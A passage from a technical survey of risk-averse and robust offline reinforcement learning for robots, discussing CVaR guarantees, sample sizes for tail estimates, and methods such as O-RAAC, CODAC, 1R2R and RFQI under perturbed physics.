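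E is the average over episodes in the nominal environment. Each ξ multiplies the probability of one trajectory, and the second condition makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With α = 0.1, no trajectory can become more than ten times as likely as before. The average is lowest when each trajectory in the worst tenth gets weight 10 and all others get 0, so the lowest average equals the mean return of the worst tenth.

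If a change to the environment makes no trajectory more than ten times as likely, the policy's average return in the changed environment is at least as high as its 0.1-CVaR in the original one.

Chow and colleagues show how the limit applies step by step. They imagine an opponent who can multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, as long as the product of the factors along any trajectory does not exceed 1/α. (They work with costs instead of returns, so the opponent tries to raise the average cost.) With α = 0.1, the limit is 10, so the opponent could double the probability of a bad transition at three steps (2 × 2 × 2 = 8) but not at a fourth. Some robust methods allow the worst to happen at every step, which Chow and colleagues regard as much more conservative.

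The shared limit makes the guarantee weak against changes that persist. Suppose the chance of a fine for the fast car rises from 0.2 to q at every step. A trajectory with 13 fines becomes (q/0.2)¹³ times as likely, which exceeds 10 once q passes about 0.24. The strict guarantee no longer holds beyond that point, although the policy's calculated average doesn't fall below −4 until q reaches about 0.41. In longer episodes, the guarantee covers even smaller changes per step. If a change raises the probability of some transition by the same factor at each of a hopper's 1,000 steps, the guarantee holds only up to a factor of about 1.0023.

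The guarantee does not cover a changed mass in a deterministic simulator. The standard hopper simulation has some randomness in its starting position, but after that a given state and action always lead to the same next state. A heavier torso changes that next state, so the resulting trajectory had zero probability in the nominal environment. That probability stays zero when multiplied by ten, or under any other reweighting of the nominal episodes.

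A hopper's 0.1-CVaR at the nominal mass therefore gives no lower bound on its average return with a heavier torso. Policy F has a perfect tail return at the nominal mass but falls every time with the heaviest torso. Adding slight random noise to the simulator might give the new trajectories a non-zero probability, but a heavier torso affects every step, so the changes in probability would soon exceed the limit that 0.1-CVaR allows.

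The slow car has the same weakness. Its 33 steps are consistent with accelerating to a speed of about 0.87 and staying there. If the speed limit drops from 1 to 0.8, the slow car spends about 24 steps above the limit, while the fast car spends about 15. With a 20% chance of a fine at each of those steps, the slow policy averages −80 and the fast one 55. The original 0.1-CVaR did not reflect this risk because the slow car never received a fine under the old limit.

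Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested an offline version of RAAC on simulated robots. The simulations lacked randomness, so they added random penalties to the rewards, for instance when the hopper leaned too far, to create a risk to avoid. A policy with a good tail return in such a test has some protection if the penalties become more frequent, but not the same protection if the robot becomes heavier.

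Foffano and colleagues state more generally that optimising CVaR makes a policy robust to errors in the model of the environment. The dual form supports this for errors in the probabilities of outcomes the model includes, but not for outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability. Their method, which learns online, reweights trajectories from a learned generative model. That model adds random noise during generation, so it may produce some trajectories that the original simulator would not. They report that the method outperforms other robust methods when physical parameters change, a result that reweighting the simulator's own episodes would not be enough to explain.

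Another way to cover changes in mass is to include them in the set of outcomes from the start. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) considers a learner that is uncertain which environment it is in and assigns a probability to each possibility. The opponent can then change the probabilities of both the environments and the transitions within them, as long as the combined change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. With ten equally likely torso masses and α = 0.1, the opponent can raise the probability of one mass from 0.1 to 1 if it leaves the transitions unchanged. The average return at each of the ten masses is therefore at least the CVaR over the pooled episodes, but this guarantee doesn't extend to any other mass. A dataset recorded on one robot covers only one of the ten masses, so a learner would need a model or further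 recordings to use this result.

### How many episodes a tail needs

A tail estimate uses only a small share of the episodes in a test. Chen and colleagues run 20 episodes per policy and condition, so the worst tenth contains two. In a test of that size, the hopper that falls in 5% of episodes, with a true 0.1-CVaR of 1,800, would fall once on average.

| Falls in 20 episodes | Probability | Estimated 0.1-CVaR |
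|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 3,000 |
| One | 38% | 1,800 |
| Two or more | 26% | 600 |

In more than a third of such tests, the hopper seems never to fall. The root-mean-square error is about 950 for the 0.1-CVaR but about 120 for the average return over the same episodes. The 0.1-CVaR estimate is also slightly too high on average, with a mean of about 1,910 over many repeated tests.

Pooling 20 episodes from each of five training seeds would put ten episodes in the tail, but all ten could come from one badly trained policy. In that case, the tail return would mostly reflect how reliably the algorithm trains rather than how often a typical policy has a bad episode.

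In their robot experiments, Armengol Urpí and colleagues ran 20 episodes at a time during training and kept the version of the policy with the best 0.1-CVaR, which was calculated from the worst two episodes. They then evaluated that version on 100 episodes, so the tail contained the worst ten.

Statistical theory gives a sense of how the required sample grows. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) limits the probability that an estimate from n episodes is wrong by more than ε. With α as the tail fraction, and for returns with finite variance, the limit is

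8 × exp(−c n α² ε²)

where c depends on the distribution of returns. To keep this limit the same while moving from the worst tenth to the worst hundredth, an experimenter needs 100 times as many episodes. Halving the error takes four times as many. These figures come from an upper bound, and a particular robot may need fewer. Even so, just keeping the same number of episodes in the tail takes ten times as many when α shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01.

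*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives guarantees for CVaR that hold only if extreme outcomes are sufficiently rare, a condition its guarantees for VaR do not need. Returns in a short simulated episode usually meet this condition because they stay within a limited range. Repair costs on real machines might not, since one accident can cost more than all the others together.

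Counting failures is simpler than estimating CVaR. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact binomial method to find the highest failure rate consistent with a test. At 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure bound the rate below 5%. Reaching the same bound takes 77 episodes if one fails and 306 if ten fail. By the same method, 20 episodes without a failure only rule out rates above about 11%.

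### Mean reward and failures over 10,000 episodes

GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each policy in each condition, so the worst tenth would contain 1,000. They report failure rates and, for some policies, mean rewards, but not CVaR. The simulated robots were a four-legged "ant", a simple point robot and a car. An episode counts as a failure if the robot doesn't complete its task or if its total cost for unsafe behaviour exceeds 100.

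GS and colleagues trained each policy online for ten million interactions, rather than on fixed data, then froze it before adding any perturbation. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a limit on safety costs during training. The results therefore show how average return and failures can diverge in frozen policies, but not how much they diverge in policies trained on recorded data.

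The figures below are for TRPO with the safety limit. The command errors are random, and their size is set as a fraction of each command's full range.

| Robot and condition | Mean reward | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, unperturbed | 2,863 | 0.8% |
| Ant, command errors of 0.05 | 2,069 | 13.1% |
| Ant, command errors of 0.10 | 1,198 | 36.0% |
| Car, unperturbed | 23.4 | 4.6% |
| Car, commands five steps late | 18.6 | 4.2% |

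With command errors of 0.05, the ant's mean reward fell by 28% and its failure rate rose sixteenfold. If the failed episodes also had the lowest rewards, which seems likely but which GS and colleagues don't report, the worst tenth of episodes went from mostly successes to all failures. The 0.1-CVaR would then have fallen by much more than the mean. In a milder test, with errors of up to 0.03 in both readings and commands, the ant's mean reward fell by only 5% while its failure rate more than doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

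The delayed car showed the opposite pattern. Its mean reward fell by 20%, but its failure rate decreased only slightly, which could easily be chance. These results would fit a car that does its task less efficiently but no less safely. A drop in mean reward is therefore not enough to conclude that failures have become more common.

Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. When GS and colleagues made mild changes to the car's surroundings, the PPO policy trained without a safety limit still completed its task in every episode. But it exceeded the safety budget in 91% of episodes, up from 20% in the original layout, and a score based only on reaching the goal would have missed that increase.

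Ten thousand episodes are enough to estimate a failure rate precisely. For the unperturbed ant, the observed rate was 0.81% and the upper limit, adjusted for testing nine conditions, was 1.04%. The limits on mean reward are much looser. GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that rewards lie within a known range, and their margin of 300 points corresponds to a range of 20,000. The resulting lower limit is useful for the ant, at 2,563, but not for the car, which had a mean reward of about 23 and a lower limit of −277.

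Even with this many episodes, a small difference in failure rate can decide whether a policy is approved. GS and colleagues approve a policy in a given condition if the upper limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. In one set of tests, they rejected the policy on the unperturbed car, where the upper limit was 5.10%, but approved it when they added random errors to the car's commands, where the limit was 4.93%. The observed failure rates were 4.60% and 4.44%, close enough for chance to explain the difference. Each verdict is also based on a single training seed.

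## Policies trained to protect their worst episodes

Most offline methods train a policy to maximise its average return. Training it to maximise its tail return instead should improve its worst episodes, perhaps while lowering its average return. It might also help the policy in a changed environment, although the mathematical guarantee for this is narrow. Several offline methods use this idea, but their experiments mostly measure how a policy handles bad luck in the nominal environment. The clearest test on changed robots used policies that learned in simulation rather than from recordings.

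### How O-RAAC learns from recorded data

Armengol Urpí and colleagues adapted RAAC, the learner that produced the slow car, to fixed datasets. In the offline version, *O-RAAC*, a critic estimates returns, an imitation model proposes actions like those in the data, and an actor adjusts the proposals to improve the worst outcomes.

A conventional critic gives a single value, Q(s, a), for each state and action. O-RAAC's critic takes a third input, a level τ between 0 and 1, and gives the return at that quantile, Z(s, a; τ). For a hopper about to push off hard, it might give 3,000 at τ = 0.5 but only 600 at τ = 0.05, meaning the push usually works but occasionally ends in a fall.

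For each recorded transition, the algorithm draws two random levels, τ and τ′, and computes an error:

δ = r + γ Z(s′, a′; τ′) − Z(s, a; τ)

Here a′ is the action the current policy would take in the next state. The training loss multiplies the penalty for an error by τ if the estimate was too low and by 1 − τ if it was too high. At τ = 0.1, it therefore penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This pushes the estimate down until only about a tenth of outcomes fall below it.

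To train the actor for 0.1-CVaR, the algorithm draws eight levels between 0 and 0.1, averages the critic's estimates at those levels, and changes the actor to raise that average. Drawing the levels from the whole range between 0 and 1 would give the ordinary average return. Armengol Urpí and colleagues call that risk-neutral version O-D4PG.

The imitation model works much like the one in BCQ, and the final action is

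a = b + λ ξ(s, b)

where b is the proposed action and ξ is the actor's correction. With λ close to 0, the policy copies the behaviour policy, including its risky habits. With λ close to 1, extrapolation error returns. The best values lay between 0.05 and 0.5 and differed between robots, and most of the experiments used 0.25. Without the imitation model, the algorithm failed almost completely. Its average return on the hopper's medium data was 113, compared with 1,482 for the full method.

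### Random penalties on three robots

The test used D4RL's medium and expert datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Armengol Urpí and colleagues introduced risk by adding random penalties to the rewards. HalfCheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step where its speed exceeded 4 for the medium data or 10 for the expert data. Hopper had the same chance of losing 50 points when its torso tilted by more than 0.1 radians, and Walker2d had the same chance of losing 30 points when its torso tilted by more than 0.5 radians. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps for HalfCheetah and 500 for the other two.

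For each dataset, the table compares O-RAAC with whichever of two risk-neutral methods, O-D4PG or BEAR, had the better 0.1-CVaR. BEAR is an offline method that penalises policies for deviating from the recorded behaviour. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Dataset | O-RAAC mean | O-RAAC 0.1-CVaR | Risk-neutral mean | Risk-neutral 0.1-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 331 ± 30 | 214 ± 36 | 341 ± 20 (O-D4PG) | 66 ± 34 |
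| HalfCheetah-expert | 1,180 ± 78 | 595 ± 191 | 1,010 ± 153 (O-D4PG) | 556 ± 263 |
| Walker2d-medium | 1,282 ± 20 | 751 ± 154 | 1,318 ± 31 (BEAR) | 517 ± 66 |
| Walker2d-expert | 2,006 ± 56 | 1,172 ± 71 | 1,783 ± 32 (BEAR) | 1,017 ± 49 |
| Hopper-medium | 1,482 ± 4 | 1,416 ± 28 | 1,575 ± 8 (BEAR) | 1,252 ± 47 |
| Hopper-expert | 1,385 ± 33 | 980 ± 28 | 1,180 ± 12 (BEAR) | 852 ± 30 |

O-RAAC had the better tail return on all six datasets. On HalfCheetah-medium, its 0.1-CVaR was more than three times that of O-D4PG, with almost the same mean. On Hopper-medium, its tail return was better but its mean was 6% below BEAR's. The lead on HalfCheetah-expert is much smaller than the standard deviations and could be chance. A version of O-RAAC trained for 0.25-CVaR also beat the 0.1 version on 0.1-CVaR in both HalfCheetah datasets, scoring 252 and 695, so training for exactly the tail that the test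 measures is not always best.

The HalfCheetah-medium figures allow a rough estimate of how O-RAAC's behavior differed from O-D4PG's. If penalties cause all the variation between episodes and their total roughly follows a bell curve, the 0.1-CVaR of a policy that spends n steps above the speed limit is about 37√n points below its mean. The observed gaps of 117 and 275 points then correspond to about 10 steps for O-RAAC and 55 for O-D4PG. Each of those steps reduces the score by 7 points on average, so O-RAAC must have earned about 400 points before penalties and O-D4PG about 725. O-RAAC apparently ran more slowly but avoided enough penalties to make up for the lost speed.

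By the same estimate, doubling the chance of a penalty to 20% would lower O-RAAC's average to about 260 and O-D4PG's to about −45. O-RAAC would therefore hold up far better under this change, although Armengol Urpí and colleagues did not test it.

"Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports that O-RAAC performs well under "natural distribution shift", a term it uses for policy-induced shift. The robots had the same mass, motors and floor in training and testing, and the penalties followed the same rules. The results therefore don't measure how much performance O-RAAC loses when the environment changes.

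### Why the average returns were also good

O-RAAC, which trains for the worst episodes, had a higher average return than O-D4PG, which trains for the average, on five of the six datasets. The two methods differ only in this objective. A policy trained well for the average should have at least as high an average return as one trained for its worst episodes, so O-D4PG must have missed better policies on those five datasets.

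Armengol Urpí and colleagues give two reasons for O-RAAC's good average returns. Cautious robots fall later, so they collect rewards for longer. Because CVaR is a pessimistic estimate of the average return, maximising it may also protect the policy from critic errors, especially when the data are not very diverse.

Dividing the average return by the average episode length gives a rough check on the first reason.

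| Dataset and method | Mean return | Average steps | Return per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-expert, O-RAAC | 1,385 | 494 | 2.8 |
| Hopper-expert, BEAR | 1,180 | 431 | 2.7 |
| Hopper-expert, O-D4PG | 783 | 268 | 2.9 |
| Walker2d-expert, O-RAAC | 2,006 | 432 | 4.6 |
| Walker2d-expert, BEAR | 1,783 | 463 | 3.9 |

On Hopper-expert, longer episodes account for nearly all of O-RAAC's lead over the two risk-neutral methods. Episode length cannot explain O-RAAC's lead on Walker2d-expert, where BEAR stayed up longer but earned less. BEAR also lasted longer on Walker2d-medium (468 steps, compared with 397 for O-RAAC), which contradicts the paper's statement that O-RAAC's episodes were longer than its competitors'.

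The evidence for the second reason is less direct. On Hopper-expert, O-D4PG avoided leaning one way but leaned too far the other way, into postures with too few recorded examples for reliable estimates. This fits the idea that pessimism keeps O-RAAC away from overrated actions. But keeping the version with the best 0.1-CVaR may also have favoured O-RAAC. If Armengol Urpí and colleagues chose versions this way for every method, they may have passed over versions of O-D4PG with higher means.

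The penalties also narrow the difference between the two objectives. A leaning hopper loses an average of 5 points per step, more than the roughly 3 it earns by hopping at 2 metres per second, so avoiding the lean improves the average score as well as the worst episodes. For the car, by contrast, driving fast saved more points on average than the fines took away.

O-RAAC's averages look much worse on the standard D4RL tasks, which have no added penalties. *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Woo, 2025) reports an average normalised score of 31.8 for O-RAAC over twelve datasets, against 58.9 for the risk-neutral TD3+BC. Yoo and Woo attribute this weakness to O-RAAC's imitation model, which ties it too closely to the behaviour policy.

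Even with the penalties, other researchers got lower scores from the same algorithm. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) reran O-RAAC in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* and got a 0.1-CVaR of 91 on HalfCheetah-medium, compared with 214 in the original results, and 768 on Hopper-medium, compared with 1,416. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between methods, so a small lead in either paper is weak evidence that one method is better. Different ways of choosing the final version of the policy may explain part of the difference.

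### Tail training without an imitation model

Imitating the recorded actions works poorly when the behaviour policy was poor or reckless, so Ma and colleagues' method, CODAC, has no imitation model. It keeps a critic that learns quantiles and adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for actions outside the data relative to those for recorded actions. The penalty applies at every quantile, so the same critic can be used to train an actor for either the mean or CVaR.

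Ma and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, a large enough penalty makes the estimated quantiles no higher than the true ones with high probability, so the estimated CVaR is also a lower bound. The proof assumes that every action had some chance of appearing in the data at every recorded state. The result applies only to returns in the environment that produced the data, so it does not cover a robot with a heavier torso.

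One test isolates the effect of the tail objective. A simulated four-legged "ant" must reach a goal quickly, and a circular region on the way carries a small chance of a large penalty. The dataset is the training history of a risk-neutral agent that often crossed the region. CODAC-C maximises the 0.1-CVaR, and CODAC-N maximises the mean. The comparison also includes conservative Q-learning (CQL), a risk-neutral method that lowers value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

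| Method | Mean return | 0.1-CVaR | Steps in the risky region, over 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC-C | −456 | −687 | 348 |
| CODAC-N | −433 | −847 | 936 |
| O-RAAC | −788 | −1,247 | 1,196 |
| CQL | −968 | −1,887 | 1,854 |

Switching the training objective from the mean return to CVaR, the average return over the worst episodes, made the average return about 5% worse. It also improved the tail return by 19% and cut the time spent in the risky region by almost two thirds. A policy can therefore become more cautious than the agent that produced its data.

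On the D4RL robots with random penalties, the benefit was less consistent. CODAC-C had a better 0.1-CVaR than CODAC-N on four of six medium and medium-replay datasets, but on Walker2d-medium it scored 902, below CODAC-N (1,159) and CQL (1,344). Ma and colleagues suggest that the mean and CVaR are highly correlated on these datasets, and that training on CVaR can be unstable because tail estimates vary more. They don't describe any change to the robots' physics at test time.

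### Risk aversion as a response to missing data

A policy can also have a bad episode because its model of the robot was wrong. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses risk aversion to protect against both this and ordinary bad luck. Its algorithm, 1R2R, learns several models of the robot from the same recording. It then trains the policy on simulated transitions from these models, giving extra weight to next states with low value. The models make similar predictions for states and actions with plenty of data, but their predictions vary widely elsewhere. Some of the next states predicted there have very low value, so the policy learns to avoid those states and actions.

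Rigter and colleagues work through a case with one-dimensional states. Each model predicts a bell curve of next states with standard deviation σ_A, which represents randomness in the environment. The centres of these curves differ between models with standard deviation σ_E, which represents missing data. If the value of the next state changes in proportion to the state, with slope K, its standard deviation is

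K √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

With K = 1, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the result is 5, and the 0.1-CVaR is about 8.8 below the mean. An action with a perfectly predictable outcome (σ_A = 0) would get the same deduction if the models disagreed about it by 5 (σ_E = 5). 1R2R therefore needs no separate penalty to keep the policy near the data.

It also applies the risk measure at every step rather than once to the whole episode. With α = 0.1, the imagined opponent can make a bad transition up to ten times as likely at each step, whereas Chow and colleagues impose one limit shared across all steps. The method therefore covers changes that persist through an episode, such as a permanently higher chance of a penalty, as long as the models include the bad outcome.

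σ_E measures a shortage of data, not the chance that the robot will change, so it does not account for a heavier torso. A million transitions from one hopper can make the models agree closely about that hopper. In the states the policy visits most, 1R2R would then add little protection against a different mass, and a larger dataset from the same hopper would reduce that protection further. Rigter and colleagues report strong results on deterministic benchmarks and better results than earlier methods on tail objectives in random environments, but they set out to address the shift caused by the policy, not by changes to the robot.

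Yoo and Woo's method instead accounts for errors in the critic. It trains several critics and builds a set of plausible return distributions around the most pessimistic one, with a larger set when the critics disagree more. The actor then maximises the tail return under the worst distribution in the set, with an extra term that keeps its actions close to the data.

They tested it on financial trading and on a simulated drone that flies past obstacles to a goal in wind. With training aimed at the worst half of episodes, the drone reached the goal in 88.0% of episodes. The success rate was 81.8% for a simpler method without the set of distributions, 65.0% for CODAC and 23.0% for O-RAAC. The standard deviations for the top two methods were about 5 percentage points, so the lead over the simpler method is modest. The wind is part of the task rather than a perturbation of the environment, and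 the results don't compare calm and windy conditions, so they don't show how much performance any policy lost because of wind.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) examines how a learner should combine critics that disagree. A common approach takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, which can be more pessimistic than any of the critics. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 2, and another values them at 2 and 10. Taking the lowest estimates gives 2 for each action, so a policy that chooses each action half the time is valued at 2, even though both critics value it at 6.

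Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minimums with an uncertainty set of value combinations. One version of the set contains all mixtures of the critics' estimates, and another is an ellipsoid that covers 90% of them. On LunarLander with only 1,000 recorded transitions, the ellipsoid method's normalised return was 97, compared with 69 for the separate minimums. With 100,000 transitions, the returns were closer, at 104 and 98.

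The uncertainty set here contains value estimates, whereas the one in RRLS contains physical environments. Chenreddy and Delage varied the dataset size and the behaviour policy's attitude to risk, and they describe the resulting differences as distributional shifts. These variations change the recorded data but not the test environment. Their tasks were also games and simple control problems with a short list of possible actions, so the results may not apply to robots with continuous torques.

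### A quadruped in eight changed environments

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, did change the environment after training. They trained policies for a four-legged robot online, in simulation on flat ground. The simulator varied the sensor noise and the joint gain, which sets how strongly the motors correct a joint's position. The policies therefore had some preparation for change that an offline-trained policy would lack.

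Zeng and Dixit maximise the average return while requiring the CVaR to stay above a threshold, rather than maximising CVaR directly. This uses both successful episodes and the worst ones, whereas methods that train only on the worst episodes learn little from successes. In each round of training, the threshold becomes 0.7 times its previous value plus 0.3 times the policy's current VaR, the cut-off return for the worst episodes. CVaR is never higher than VaR, so the policy's worst episodes usually still need improving.

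They trained cautious policies at five levels of α, from 0.05 to 0.75, and compared them with policies trained by PPO, the same kind of learner without the tail requirement. They trained ten policies of each type and ran each policy in 1,000 parallel simulations per environment.

| Change at test time | Which policies did best |
|---|---|
| Drifting random error in the velocity readings | lower α; α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR |
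| Joint commands 0.05 seconds late | lower α; α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR |
| Rough ground with height differences of up to 10 cm | lower α |
| A random horizontal push every 5 seconds | lower α |
| Floor friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | α = 0.25 |
| Old sensor readings in place of current ones, with probability 0.6 | α = 0.25 |
| Joint gain between 10 and 50 | PPO |
| A 20-degree slope | PPO |

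Training for the worst episodes thus helped in several changed environments, including some with altered timing and terrain that reweighting ordinary episodes would not cover. But the most cautious policy was not always the best. According to the paper's abstract, the cautious policy nearly doubled mean and tail performance in unseen environments, but it did so in only two of the eight.

Zeng and Dixit say PPO won in these two conditions because they were closest to training. Their settings make this doubtful, since the joint gain varied only between 22 and 27 in training, much less than in the test, and the training ground had no slope. Cautious policies may instead be bad at climbing, which would explain at least the result on the slope.

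Trials on a real Unitree Go2 robot lend this some support. Zeng and Dixit ran three of the policies on flat ground, a ramp, and turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

| Surface | Measure | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | Success rate | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| | Reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
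| Turf over cones | Success rate | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| | Reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

On the ramp, the most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb at all in 30% of trials. PPO moved faster but could lose its balance when a foot hit something unexpected. On the turf, the most cautious policy succeeded most often, where success meant staying upright and following commands for 80 seconds. In a demonstration at full speed, however, it stopped moving when a foot caught in a cone, which may be better or worse than falling, depending on the job.

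The differences in success rate are also uncertain. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and surface, so the gap between 85% and 55% is only four or five trials. The percentages don't match whole numbers of successes out of 15, which suggests rounding or a different number of trials.

Because no level of caution was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit used a bandit algorithm to choose among the three policies while the robot walked. The algorithm adds a bonus to the average reward of policies it has tried less often, then runs the policy with the highest total. The policies' weights do not change. Within about two minutes, the algorithm settled on PPO on flat ground and on α = 0.25 on the ramp.

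The rule compares policies by average reward, so on the turf it split its selections between α = 0.25 and PPO and rejected α = 0.05, which had the highest success rate. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the rule does not account for the risk of failure. The same approach could choose among several offline-trained policies, but the robot would have to try each one in the changed environment and might fall.

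## Changed masses, friction and body shape

Unlike Zeng and Dixit's quadruped, an offline-trained policy usually learns from a robot whose body and joints never change. To try to prepare such policies for a heavier torso or a stiffer knee, researchers have mainly either trained on the original recordings as if an opponent could make every step turn out worse, or added recordings from a second robot with a different body.

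### From a heavier body to a lower return

In a simplified model of a hopper, the leg pushes off with a constant force for a fixed time. In the recording, this force is twice the robot's weight, so half of it supports the body and half accelerates it upward. If the body becomes 10% heavier, the same push leaves 10% less force to accelerate 10% more mass, so take-off speed and flight time both fall by 18%. A 10% increase in gravity shortens the flight by the same amount. In either case, the foot lands before it has swung as far forward as usual, and the torso tips over it.

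A trained policy reads the state every 8 milliseconds and can respond when the torso rises too slowly, so small changes in mass often reduce performance only slightly. But because it learned its corrections on the original robot, it responds to a slow take-off with the torque that would have fixed one there, which is again too weak. After a few such steps, the hopper may be low, tilted and badly timed in a combination that isn't in the data, where the policy's commands are unreliable even for the original body.

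Other physical changes start the same process in different ways. A foot slips only when the horizontal force exceeds what the floor's friction can hold, so a floor can become gradually more slippery without any effect and then cause a fall. A longer thigh puts the foot in a different place even when every joint reaches its recorded angle. A joint with a reduced range stops partway through a motion that the policy commands.

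The last stage is the fall, which ends the episode. Suppose a hopper earns 3 points per step and has the same chance of falling at every step.

| Chance of a fall at each step (invented numbers) | Average steps, out of 1,000 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 952 | 2,855 |
| 0.1% | 632 | 1,897 |
| 1% | 100 | 300 |

The first tenfold increase in the risk of falling cuts the return by about a third, and the next cuts what is left by 84%. Return plotted against torso mass can therefore stay nearly level and then drop steeply, even if the risk grows steadily. HalfCheetah episodes do not end after a fall, so the robot loses return mainly by running more slowly or flailing in place.

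### The robust Bellman update

An ordinary Q-value assumes that the next state will be like those in the recording. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, drop this assumption. Their algorithm, *robust fitted Q-iteration* (RFQI), trains the policy for the worst environment in an uncertainty set, using data from the nominal environment alone. Its update is

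Q(s, a) ← r + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in the next state, P is a probability distribution over next states, and E is the average under P. The uncertainty set U(s, a) contains every P that satisfies

½ × Σ |P(s′) − P₀(s′)| ≤ ρ

P₀ is the distribution in the nominal environment, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The left-hand side is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability an opponent would have to move to turn P₀ into P. With ρ = 0.5, the opponent can move half of the probability.

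Panaganti and colleagues assume that the robot has a *fail state*, such as having collapsed, from which it never recovers or earns a reward. The opponent does the most damage by moving probability from the best next states to the fail state. Suppose a push-off leads to a state worth 300 with probability 0.8 and to one worth 100 with probability 0.2, for an average of 260. With ρ = 0.5, the opponent moves 0.5 of the probability from the better state to the fail state, which is worth 0, and the average falls to 0.3 × 300 + 0.2 × 100 = 110. This average equals 1 − ρ times the CVaR of the next state's value at α = 1 − ρ, so RFQI is closely related to the methods that train for the tail return.

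The learner has no data from the other environments in the set, but it doesn't need any. The minimum over P equals

the maximum over η of (1 − ρ)η − E₀[(η − V(s′))₊]

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. E₀ is the average in the nominal environment, which the recorded next states can estimate. Solving for η separately at every state and action would take too long, so RFQI trains a second network to predict the best η for each pair. It then fits Q to the resulting targets and repeats.

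Because the standard hopper simulation is deterministic once an episode has begun, the opponent has nothing to choose between, and the robust update reduces to

Q(s, a) ← r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′)

This is the ordinary update with a smaller discount factor. Panaganti and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5 for the hopper, which gives a discount factor of 0.495. A reward ten steps (80 milliseconds) ahead then counts for less than 0.1% of its value, compared with 90% under the ordinary update. Errors in the η network don't change this conclusion, because they can only lower the target as long as V(s′) is positive. RFQI should therefore make the hopper very short-sighted. It is unclear why this would help it handle a heavier torso, and it could reduce performance even when nothing has changed.

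RFQI has a mathematical guarantee that its policy comes close to the best possible worst-case return over the set, provided the data cover whatever any policy might do in the nominal environment and the networks can represent the required functions. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, guaranteeing a result within a tenth of the maximum possible return takes more than 40 billion transitions, before counting the constants in the formula. This figure comes from an upper bound, so less data may be enough. The experiments used a million transitions for the legged robots.

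### RFQI on altered robots

The working version of RFQI uses most of BCQ's components, including its generative model. Panaganti and colleagues compared RFQI with fitted Q-iteration (FQI), the same kind of learner without the opponent. They changed one physical parameter at a time and plotted the average return. The values below are their approximate figures for the legged robots.

| Robot and data | Change | FQI return | RFQI return |
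|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed data | foot-joint stiffness from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL medium | joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah, D4RL medium | joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

In the second row, RFQI kept almost all of its unperturbed return. It also did better than FQI when the hopper's gravity or joint friction changed. These were early results for a robust method trained only on recordings, and the gaps are large. The plots show averages over 20 runs, with bands of half a standard deviation rather than the usual full one, and they don't show how bad the worst episodes were.

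RFQI's advantage over FQI depended on the training data and on which parameter changed. The mixed hopper data came from a behaviour policy that had trained with its motors limited to 85% of their range and took a random action 30% of the time while recording. On these data, RFQI beat FQI when the motor range changed at test time. On the D4RL medium data, the two performed about equally when the motor range changed or the hopper's thigh joint became stiffer. They also performed similarly on HalfCheetah when damping or joint friction changed, although RFQI had handled damping changes well on the hopper. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that some changes are too hard to handle when the data contain little information about the parameter. The mixed-data result fits this explanation because the behaviour policy had trained with limited motors.

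The shorter horizon may also explain part of RFQI's advantage. FQI used the same γ of 0.99, so its value estimates depended on long chains of predictions, where extrapolation errors could build up. With a γ of 0.495, later predictions have much less effect on the estimates, while the BCQ-style proposals keep the hopper moving much as it did in the recorded data. Training FQI with a γ of 0.495 would test this explanation. If it held up as well as RFQI, the opponent would probably explain little of RFQI's advantage.

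RFQI's unperturbed return on the hopper's medium data is surprisingly high at 3,000, a normalised score of about 93. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists published hopper-medium scores between 59 and 68 for TD3+BC, CQL and IQL. Some newer methods pass 100, so 93 is possible, but the dataset versions may also differ.

In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticise RFQI's design, arguing that methods built on fitted Q-iteration learn only deterministic policies, suit robots with many motors poorly, and are very sensitive to errors in the Q-values. The last objection is the most serious for offline learning, where such errors are common. The objection about many motors applies more to RFQI's theory than to its implementation, which uses a network to adjust its proposed actions. Cui and colleagues also report that their own robust method trains in less than a fifth of the time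 RFQI needs.

The DR-SAC method earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of SAC in tests on five tasks with perturbations. A SAC reward close to zero may have inflated that highest ratio.

### Does the uncertainty set contain a heavier hopper?

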